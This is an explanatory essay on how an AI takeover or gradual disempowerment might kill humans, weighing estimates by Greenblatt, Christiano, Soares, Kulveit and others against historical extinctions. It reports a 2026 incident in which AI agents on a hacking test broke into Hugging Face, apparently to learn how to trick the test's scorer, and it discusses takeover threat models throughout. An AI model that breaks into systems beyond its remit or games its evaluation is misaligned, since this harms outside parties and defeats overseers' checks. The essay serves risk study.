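Keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion, because moving industry off the planet takes time. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thinks it would be even shorter, perhaps hours or days, with the very fast development that Soares and Yudkowsky expect. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

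Waiting a month would lose very little for an AI that plans to use resources across much of the universe. If the expansion of the universe carries one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, a month's delay loses the AI about one sixty-billionth of them. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources, while Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone.

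Christiano compares this with what people spend on things they care about only a little. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI that was as generous to humans as humans are to minor causes would keep humans alive.

Greenblatt distinguishes several ways an AI could spare people. Preserving the Earth would take the most resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would take fewer. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would take the least, which he thinks might be about a trillionth of the AI's resources. He counts such a scan as death unless the person would accept it after thinking it over. An AI that cared only slightly about people might choose one of the options that take fewer resources. It might also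 decide that a shelter for ten thousand people was enough, in which case humanity would avoid extinction but almost everybody would die.

These figures are shares of what the AI will eventually own, but sparing people would take a much larger share of what it has at the beginning. The average person now uses about 2,500 watts. Supplying that to eight billion people would take all the energy of an industry the size of today's. After that industry had doubled in size ten times, it would take about a tenth of one per cent, and for an AI that captured all the sun's light it would take about one part in nineteen trillion. The small eventual share would help people only if they survived the early period, when supplying them would take a large part of the AI's energy.

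### Would an AI care at all?

Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care slightly about people, because a mind could come to care in many ways. He suspects that few minds have simple and coherent preferences, and thinks an AI might well care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care a bit about people, but not one as low as 10%.

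Soares disagrees. He argues that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem (making AI systems want what their developers intend). *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness has many specific details. A very different mind would fill them in differently, and the result would probably be far from anything people would call nice. The same point is central to *Resources for Chapter 5*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as is the claim that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI would therefore be unlikely to keep them for practical reasons either.

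This answer is consistent with the claim that keeping people alive would take few resources. An AI would then not have to care much to do so, but it would still have to care about the right thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved substitute, which he counts as killing people. He compares this with people who set out to preserve nature and then change it to end the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, people's fondness for dogs led them to breed pugs and poodles but did very little for wolves.

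An AI that cared about particular people would be less tempted to replace them. Parents who love their daughter don't want a more cheerful child in her place, but someone who just likes having children around might accept the swap. Nobody knows which kind of attachment training would produce, if it produced either. AI models learn from human writing, which is full of attachment to particular people, so they could plausibly acquire some of it. But they also learn from users' approval, and an AI that cared only about approval could get more of it from simulated people who constantly praised it.

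Greenblatt argues that reflection would probably rid an AI of any wish to harm the people now alive. The same argument makes his optimism harder to defend, because a wish to protect them is just as specific and reflection might remove that too.

Greenblatt has another reason for hope, which is that even if the AI doesn't care about people, someone else might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. The AI might one day meet aliens willing to trade for human lives. Some writers also believe in "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. In Christiano's example, people who kept control of their own AI simulate other AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that treat people well. An AI that had really defeated humanity couldn't be sure it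 wasn't in such a simulation, so it would have some reason to treat them well.

These ideas are very speculative. Soares regards one version of acausal trade as mumbo-jumbo, though he finds it plausible that an AI might store records of human brains to sell to aliens. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that the aliens would have to be not just kind but so concerned about humans in particular that a trillion happy beings of some other sort couldn't make up for losing them.

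Current AI systems provide little evidence about any of this, but some have harmed outsiders without apparent hostility. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack, according to their written reasoning, was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They attacked Hugging Face because they thought it had something useful, much as an indifferent AI might take a field. The incident is weak evidence about whether AI systems would let people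 die, since nobody's survival was at stake, and the agents' written reasoning may have left out some of their motives.

### When a month is too long

Even an AI that cared slightly about people might not spare them. Greenblatt describes three situations in which slight concern would not prevent mass death from industrial expansion: the AI is impatient, it is racing other AIs, or it never acts on such a small priority.

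He gives the example of an impatient AI that would lose more than a millionth of everything it values if it were delayed by a month. Such an AI need not be very impatient by human standards. If an AI values results a fraction $\rho$ less for each year they are delayed, it loses about $\rho/12$ of the total value of its plans by delaying them all by a month. That exceeds a millionth once $\rho$ is above 0.0012% a year. An AI that discounted the future at 3% a year, as many investors do, would lose about a quarter of one per cent by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than Greenblatt's estimate for a patient AI.

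Impatient AI systems would be less interested in taking over, though, and one that did take over might still put people in shelters if it could do so without delaying its other plans.

A race between AIs can push even a patient one to expand quickly. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. The AIs would lose almost nothing in the long run if they all slowed down together, but if only one did, its rivals might use their lead to defeat it and take everything.

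Suppose two AIs are equally strong, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined industry. One of them delays its expansion by a time $\Delta$ to protect people. If industry doubles in a time $d$, that AI's chance of winning falls from a half to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{\Delta/d}}$$

If industry doubles every year, a month's delay reduces the chance from 50% to about 48.6%. The chance falls to 33% if industry doubles every month, and to about 5% if it doubles every week. Even the smallest of these losses, about 1.4 percentage points, is more than ten million times as large as a billionth. An AI would have to care about people a great deal to accept that loss, and an AI that cared that much would often lose to a rival that cared less.

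Both AIs would do better by agreeing to the same delay, which would leave their relative strength unchanged. Each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the deal, such as inspecting its factories. So Greenblatt counts a race as dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate. Coordination also matters when most of the AIs have no interest in rapid growth, because any that do, even if only a few, will expand anyway unless the others make a deal with them or fight them.

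Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead. If he is right, there may be no long race in which sparing people would put an AI at a serious disadvantage. But people would then depend entirely on the preferences of one AI, with no other AI to protect them if it was indifferent.

An AI could also neglect a preference for sparing people because the preference was so slight. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their main work. The failure to rescue the baiji is one example. An AI would probably do better, since it could assign a copy of itself to the task, but it would still have to act before the expansion did irreversible harm. A preference to which it would devote only a billionth of its resources might not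 get much attention in a busy decade. Greenblatt considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

He roughly estimates that if misaligned AI systems take over, there is an 85% chance that they will have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that a slight motive exists and is sufficient. He then raises the odds of survival a little, because the AI systems might care much more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

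The commenter who discussed aliens found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but put the chance of even slight concern, including concern that came from trade, at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with that range, and keeping the other numbers the same, lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and is sufficient from 68% to between 8 and 12%. Greenblatt and the commenter can therefore agree that sparing people would take extremely few resources and still reach almost opposite conclusions about whether an AI would do it.

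## Gradual disempowerment: people outbid for land, energy and food

People could sell or hand over the world's farmland and power stations to AI systems, which would then not need to seize them. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any seizure of power. In the best-known account, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen even if each AI did what its user asked, and that it could plausibly end in human extinction. They explain how people would lose influence in much more detail than how they would die, so most of the explanation of the deaths has to come from other writers.

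### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and with no guarantee that this will continue. People can steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought to keep running, which limits how badly they can treat people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

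In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Businesses therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can more easily ignore its citizens. Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do.

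AI could remove this dependence in all three areas, even without the collusion that Cowen doubts. A company whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets a faster AI decide, and a government may fear falling behind rivals that have automated their armies. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for AI. Expecting automation can itself make companies need AI more, because fewer students train as accountants if they expect AI to do the accounts.

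Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everybody an income to replace their wages. People would come to depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would then serve people only as long as the state chose to make it do so. The AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken support for the tax, as tobacco companies did for decades to protect their business.

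### From a smaller share to too little to live on

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off. They might live on investments or a state income, with a booming economy, little crime and excellent public services, while almost all economic activity serves AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, even though the economy is richer than ever.

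One way to get from the first to the second is through prices. AI might make films, medical advice and many manufactured goods very cheap, while competition from industry made land, energy and raw materials more expensive. Suppose people's income is now $k$ times what their necessities cost, and that their income grows at a yearly rate $h$ while the cost of necessities grows at a faster rate $\pi$. Their income will no longer cover their necessities after

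$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\pi - h}$$

years. If $k$ is 20, $h$ is 5% and $\pi$ is 15%, this takes thirty years. After twenty of those years people would still have almost three times what they needed, so they might not feel threatened. If the whole economy grew at 30% a year and people had started with all of its income, their share would have fallen below a thousandth by the end.

If $h$ were at least as large as $\pi$, as it might be for landowners, people would never run out. Much of the argument about gradual disempowerment is therefore about whether people would keep such property.

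Some necessities could also disappear from the market. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that businesses might abandon supply chains for human goods for more profitable work serving AI systems. High fixed costs would make this worse. If a fertiliser industry costs $1 billion a year to keep open and has 100 million customers, each must contribute $10. With one million customers, each must contribute $1,000, and many of them will drop out too. People who could have afforded food at the old price may then find that nobody is producing it.

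States could fail people in a similar way. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as soldiers would lose little if its citizens went hungry. In the past, regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they relied on the people they were failing. Kulveit and colleagues think a state that didn't rely on its people might come to treat them as threats or inconveniences. They also cite a 2018 warning by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that people might become unable to afford necessities and too weak to defend their property.

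### How the deaths might happen

Kulveit and colleagues say little about how absolute disempowerment would lead to extinction. They point out that the disempowerment would be global and permanent, that people need substantial resources to flourish, and that they might become unable even to stay alive. They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He expected pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three to cause the deaths.

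Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman later imagined such an ending in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes several ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. In the scenario they call unintentional, useful humanoid robots become common from 2027. Many people befriend them, and some countries give them legal rights. AI systems first advise politicians and then run for office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Humans become a minority of voters, and only the few who still own advanced machines matter economically.

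Farming then becomes less profitable than using the land for machines, and food runs short. The deaths that follow come by all three routes.

| Event in the scenario | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace crops | Competition | The machine economy wants the land |
| Pollution becomes toxic to people in some regions | Side effect | Factories would emit it even if nobody lived nearby |
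| Machines kill people who protest violently | Threat | The protesters are trying to take back control |
| Most of the remaining people starve | Mostly competition | Machines occupy the land that grew their food |

Critch and Tsimerman call this outcome unintentional, although the machines kill some protesters on purpose. The label is reasonable because most of the victims die of hunger and would have died even if nobody had protested. But the protests would probably not have happened without the hunger, so losing the competition for resources also leads to some people being killed as threats, as it did in Tasmania.

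The scenario depends heavily on people having no money. A food shortage normally raises the price of food until farming is profitable again, but only if hungry people can afford the higher price. The few humans who still own robots could presumably afford it, and they would have reason to keep some farms running to feed themselves. Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why these owners would die.

They also don't explain why competition would reach the last survivors. Solar panels are most valuable on flat, sunny land, so people might keep herding or fishing in cold and mountainous places that the machine economy had no use for yet. Mass death would become extinction only if that economy used nearly all habitable land, or if its pollution or waste heat reached people everywhere.

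Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they are concerned with killing. But competition for land and income could cause that kind of decline too.

### Scarcity after a long boom

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, expects the danger to come late. In August 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that AI would probably be good for the average person at first, as almost everything became cheaper. He said people might enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling. Eventually some basic resource, perhaps land or power, would become scarce again, and people would have to compete with machines for it.

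He imagines a small group of people living comfortably on an acre of land. The government or others in the economy come to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same land and sunlight could support millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving. The people would then face moral as well as economic pressure, and might lose the land even if they could pay the rent.

A rough calculation shows how large that temptation might be. An acre receives about 800 kilowatts of sunlight on average, and solar panels could turn about 160 of them into electricity, enough to run about 160 leading AI chips today. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, the acre could support about 8,000 minds. Using it for a household of ten might then seem extravagant. Supporting millions of minds would require computers more than a hundred times as efficient as the brain.

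Duvenaud also describes a political danger that could come much sooner. Protest is tolerable today partly because most people have jobs and cannot spend every day blocking roads. He thinks that if 30 or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, a state that allowed as much disruption as today would collapse. Governments would also have less reason to let people move about freely, since they would no longer need them to travel for work. If everyone lived on a fixed amount of state money, citizens might support restrictions on one another, because each successful campaigner would leave less for the rest. The state would be acting against people because their protests threatened it, though it would not need to kill them.

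He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would eventually lose even a small income, and calls this one of the vaguer parts of the argument. He gives a 70 to 80% chance of a disastrous outcome by 2100, but that includes futures in which people survive in some form. He thinks the most likely future is that people lose some influence gradually and then the rest to a faster AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment might therefore lead to extinction mainly by leaving people less able to prevent or resist a takeover.

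### Unemployment as the visible part

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026) that both can result from competing with agents that are more capable than people and want different things. People normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, making allies, persuading others and taking part in politics. An AI that is better than people at every job will probably be better at all of these too. Mass unemployment would then be the most visible part of a much wider loss of power.

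She accepts that either could happen without the other. People might lose their jobs to AI systems that cared about and looked after them, or a very capable AI might exterminate people who still had jobs. She compares the usual distinction between the two to asking drivers whether they wear a seat belt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

This is a good argument against treating jobs as a minor issue unrelated to survival. It is a weaker argument that the process ends in death, since people can lose every contest for influence and still have food. Grace also assumes that AI agents have goals that conflict with human ones. Kulveit and colleagues don't need that assumption, because they argue that ordinary competition between companies and states is enough to push people aside.

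### Could property and law protect people?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Kulveit (2025) had posted a summary of the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that people could live well in an economy run by AI, much as retired people live without working today. Hardly anyone expects retired people to die out because employers no longer need them. His argument, like that of *Life after work*, which he co-wrote, relies on people having income from property. Laws could protect that property, as they already protect each individual from the far greater power of everyone else. He adds that the English aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, but not every aristocrat became worse off.

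Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitat. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because people control the courts now and could write the laws before losing power. But someone would have to keep enforcing those laws afterwards, as Brazil sometimes did for its Indigenous peoples and colonial Tasmania did not.

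The same commenter suspected that AI systems would be better investors and would eventually own all the capital. If human wealth grew at 5% a year and AI wealth at 10%, human wealth would halve relative to AI wealth about every fifteen years. That alone would not make anyone hungry, since people's wealth would still double about every fourteen years. People would be priced out only if land and energy prices rose faster than their wealth.

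Retirement is also safer in a society where most people work. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so they have personal reasons to support pensions, but an AI will never become an elderly human. A reply on Kulveit's behalf, in a discussion of the paper on another forum, adds that a theft does limited damage to people who can still earn a living. A pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everybody lived on property, one successful confiscation could be fatal, even if the law had worked perfectly for a century before it.

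Duvenaud thinks people could end up like the British monarchy, which once held absolute power and now has very little. In the same discussion, Kulveit notes that the British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. One commenter objected that kings did not lose their power smoothly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. On this reading, the history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual decline.

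The monarchy is also weak evidence that disempowered groups die out. The royal family lost its power but kept its palaces, and as far as Duvenaud knows, the aristocracy became only a little poorer. Their disempowerment was relative, and it lasted for centuries without becoming absolute. But the aristocrats' successors were human and needed no more of the country's food than the aristocrats did, whereas a machine economy might use the farmland for something other than food.

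### Would aligned AI systems prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a writer named Tom, challenges the idea that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. Tom argues that if AI systems were truthful and did what people wanted, they could warn their owners about a coming disaster and help them avoid it. He thinks the convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. He accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved alignment, but he guesses that these are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

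He gives several reasons. Human wages may disappear, but humans will own the machines and receive the profits. AI systems can invest the money for them, so people don't have to be good investors. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them heavily. Only a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, and they would strongly want to avoid losing power and should be able to make a deal with one another. He also expects people to notice a gradual problem while they can still respond.

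Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects owners to lose control of many AI systems. He argues that owners who let their systems act freely will outcompete those who supervise theirs. Tom replies that an owner can leave a system unsupervised and still collect the profits. This seems right on this narrow point, because competition favours giving an AI autonomy more than it favours letting the AI own itself.

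Even paying its owners puts a business at some disadvantage, because it has less to reinvest. Suppose two companies start at the same size. If one pays nothing to humans and grows at 30% a year, while the other pays its owners and grows at 28%, the second will be half the size of the first after about forty-five years. Supporting people would probably take a much smaller share of a vast machine economy than those owners take from their company, so the competitive pressure to stop paying people would be weak unless land and energy became extremely expensive.

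Kulveit's main answer is that calling an AI "aligned" leaves open whom it serves. An AI that runs a government department may be loyal to the department and not to the minister or the public. People in charge of large organisations already tend to serve the organisation more than they control it, so Kulveit doubts that a few dozen leaders could choose a different course. One of his defenders in the discussion adds that leaders already often ignore good advice. Another suggests that some leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leave everything to their AI systems.

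Leaders who could afford to keep everyone alive might also prefer to use their money differently. One commenter imagines an oligarch paying for a simulation of humanity's greatest achievements and best days, or making everyone live as software to save money. Tom replies that supporting the people now alive would be very cheap, at least if they had a limited number of children.

If a few people kept all the power, extinction would be less likely than mass death. Owners who let billions of others starve would still want to survive and would probably have children. Tom's objection therefore lowers the risk of extinction more than the risk to an ordinary person, who might depend entirely on the owners' kindness. When he tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he found it hard to believe that everybody would die, because people would see it coming. He thought extinction might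 take decades of cultural change, with more and more people coming to believe that AI systems deserved to replace them.

Even if people saw the danger, they might already have lost the means to stop it. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Davidad, who thought that an irreversible loss of control might be one to five years away but that extinction would take ten to twenty, because robots are hard to build. On those figures, people could live for over a decade after their last chance to prevent extinction. Mowshowitz also doubts that countries unable to agree to pause AI development would later agree to stop using AI, when much of their economies depended on it.

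### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down. People who lose their jobs or freedoms would form movements, strike and sometimes turn to violence. In 1811 and 1812 English textile workers known as Luddites smashed the machines that threatened their livelihoods, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

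Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. He expects the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, to absorb the shock better than the United States, and China's government to control AI more tightly. He thinks fear of very advanced AI could also change politics suddenly, before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world. Warnings of disempowerment could then prevent it, if they frightened enough people into acting.

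Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss unrest and think a state with advanced AI might predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it. His own examples are also mixed, since the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and mechanisation continued. But he is right that strikes and revolts could change what happens while people still have something to withhold. The same protests twenty years later might achieve nothing, or might give the state a reason to kill the protesters.

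Differences between countries would also help for a limited time. A country that kept its farms and its human officials could shelter its people from competition for land, but only while it was strong enough to defend its borders. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries that gave up the most human control might become the most powerful. Jedlička doesn't rule this out. He says gradual disempowerment could go much as predicted for a long time before a revolt interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

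### Is human influence already falling?

There is no good measure of gradual disempowerment yet. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of GDP, the money AI systems spend without supervision and the share of major company decisions AI systems make. They would also track how complicated laws are becoming, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Duvenaud said in 2025 that some researchers, including his co-author Deger Turan, were trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but he thought it would be very hard to define what it means for a group to lose influence.

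Figures on how many people use AI don't show whether it is disempowering them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world in which everyone uses AI to write all their code. The programmers might have lost control of their work, or they might be getting more of what they want with less effort. To tell which, researchers would have to interview them or study how they make decisions.

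Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at RAND, model the problem mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They recommend tracking how many humans belong to the groups whose agreement is enough to decide something. If a company's board needed five votes to approve a plan and AI systems held five, the human members could no longer block a plan that all the AI systems supported, even if they still attended every meeting. The model shows how influence could disappear through small changes, none of which looks catastrophic, but it is not evidence that this is happening.

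A loss of influence is hard to measure partly because it is unclear how much influence people had to begin with. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate how well institutions serve people today. If so, a measured decline might be smaller than it looked, but people would also have weaker means of correcting it.

Wages could be an especially misleading sign of whether people are safe. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do every task. Moon and Boudreaux suggest a more direct check: whether an organisation could return decisions to humans if it had to. A food distributor with full shelves would still fail this check if it had dismissed everyone who knew how to run its warehouses.

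## What the cases share, and how each route changes the risk estimate

The table below compares the five historical and natural cases with the three AI scenarios. The AI rows describe outcomes that might happen.

| Case | Main route | Second route | Cost of sparing | Did anyone with power care? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Competition | Threat | High: grassland for sheep | Yes, but officials didn't enforce their orders | Population fell by over 90%; descendants survive |
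| Neanderthals | Probably competition | Chance losses in small groups | Unknown | No evidence | Gone as a population; some of their DNA survives |
| Baiji | Side effect | Competition for fish | Low for a rescue, high for a safe river | Yes, but too late | Probably extinct |
| Peoples of lowland South America | Side effect (disease) | Competition, often with killing | Low for medical care, higher for land | Increasingly, during the twentieth century | Many societies vanished; most of the rest are growing |
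| American working horses | Competition | None | About three acres of cropland per horse | Yes, people who enjoy horses | Fell by about nine-tenths, then partly recovered |
| An AI that fears people | Threat | A wish to kill | Heavy at first, trivial later | Unknown | Mass death more likely than extinction |
| An indifferent AI | Competition | Side effect (waste heat) | Tiny in the long run, large early on | Disputed | Extinction, unless the AI has some reason for restraint |
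| Gradual disempowerment | Competition | Side effect | A small share of a vast economy | Uncertain | Anything from comfort to extinction |

Competition is the main route in most rows, but it did not necessarily kill the most people. In Tasmania, competition for pasture started the war, but disease and infertility probably explain more of the decline.

One route often led to another. In Tasmania, competition for land provoked resistance that colonists came to fear, and in Brazil, epidemics made land easier to take. None of the five historical cases began with fear.

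Small remnants were fragile even after the original harm had eased, as the simulations of Neanderthals and Amazonian societies showed. Real remnants often survived by joining other groups.

Groups that survived usually had separate needs or powerful protectors. Neanderthals seem to have lasted longest in dry parts of Iberia that modern humans had not settled. The finless porpoise recovered once a government with the power to close the fishery did so, while the baiji had lived in the same river under laws that nobody enforced. The Tasmanian remnant is an exception, because it survived on small islands beyond the government's control.

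Of the five groups, only the baiji probably left no descendants. But we chose these cases because researchers have studied them well, so we can't use them to estimate how often dominated groups survive.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People make AI systems and choose what to train them on, whereas the Tasmanians had no say in what the colonists wanted. If developers can give AI systems a lasting concern for people, the systems that hold the power will also protect humanity. If training goes wrong, people lose this advantage, and the training could even endanger them if it gave an AI some odd preference about people.

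An AI also doesn't need food, or land to grow it on. Sheep farmers wanted the grass that fed the kangaroos, but machines can get energy from deserts, the sea or orbit, so their needs would overlap less with people's at first. But as the Lotka-Volterra model implies, a machine economy thousands of times larger than today's could still displace people even if it used only a little of what they need. Machines also don't breathe, whereas colonists had to keep the air and water fit for themselves, and so for the people they colonised.

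Disease caused the worst losses in South America, and AI has no direct counterpart to it. Measles could pass from a trader to a villager because their bodies were alike, but computers don't carry human diseases. An AI could help to make a pathogen and release it on purpose, but that would be deliberate killing. Pollution and waste heat are closer to an accidental epidemic, but an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect, and the immune survivors can rebuild the population. People can't become immune to waste heat, which lasts for as long as industry produces it.

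Neanderthals and Aboriginal Tasmanians have living descendants because some of them had children with the newcomers. Humans threatened by advanced AI would not have this option, because they can't have children with machines. After a global collapse, there would also be no other human society for the last survivors to join.

However, humanity is far larger and more widely spread than any group in the table. Even the roughly 800,000 survivors of RAND's hypothetical pandemic would number more than a hundred times the usual estimates of Tasmania's population in 1803.

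### Greenblatt's figures for a takeover

The most detailed numbers come from Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research and are conditional on misaligned AI systems having taken over. Extinction here means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years, not counting people who make an informed choice to stop existing.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
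| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% |
| A wish to kill people | 4% | Not given |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 22%. If no two causes are fatal in the same future, it is 23%. Greenblatt's 25% is slightly higher than either, so it is probably a rounded judgement. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, and he describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

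Industrial expansion accounts for about two-thirds of the extinction risk. Violence during the takeover kills almost as many people on average but is much less likely to kill everyone. This fits the earlier argument that an AI acting out of fear would have little reason to hunt down the last harmless survivors.

Levin, who wrote a reply to these notes, expects either very few deaths or something close to extinction. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or only a tiny number survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

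Levin expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. He doesn't state how likely a takeover is, but his numbers are consistent if it happens in the 37% of futures where more than 1% of people die. That 37% includes the 29% of futures that end in extinction or a human zoo. If half of humanity dies in the middle group, which makes up the other 8%, expected deaths are (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. On this reading, 78% of takeovers end in extinction or a human zoo, about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction alone.

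Levin compares this with airline accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes have just enough force to kill some passengers and spare the rest. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but the civilians may have no protection once their army loses. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as coolly as Greenblatt supposes, since models that defy people today often seem confused or openly malicious.

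The historical cases count against such a sharp division. Aboriginal Tasmanians and many South American peoples lost most but not all of their members, so partial destruction was common. But the survivors benefited from limits on the stronger party, such as rough country and a shortage of soldiers, that might not restrain a very powerful AI. The argument about collapsing defences is strongest for war and weaker for competition over land, where a people can lose territory for centuries without a sudden collapse.

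Duvenaud's figure of 70 to 80% is close to Levin's but measures something different. In his interview with Wiblin, he defines "doom" as a world in 2100 where almost everything he values has been destroyed, though "maybe we're not literally dead". For example, people might survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He says his estimate would fall to 5 or 10% if he counted any flourishing competition among intelligent beings as a good outcome. That lower figure isn't the probability of extinction either, because it excludes some futures in which humans die out.

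### What the surveys measure

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for 2023. The next survey took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it covered 1,580 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal.

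Two newer surveys polled narrower groups. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts about a disaster that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

Some researchers have also given personal estimates of the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave his to the BBC, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* repeats it. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

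| Who | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18% | The same |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |
| Expert panel, May and June 2026 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, before 2100 |
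| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans |

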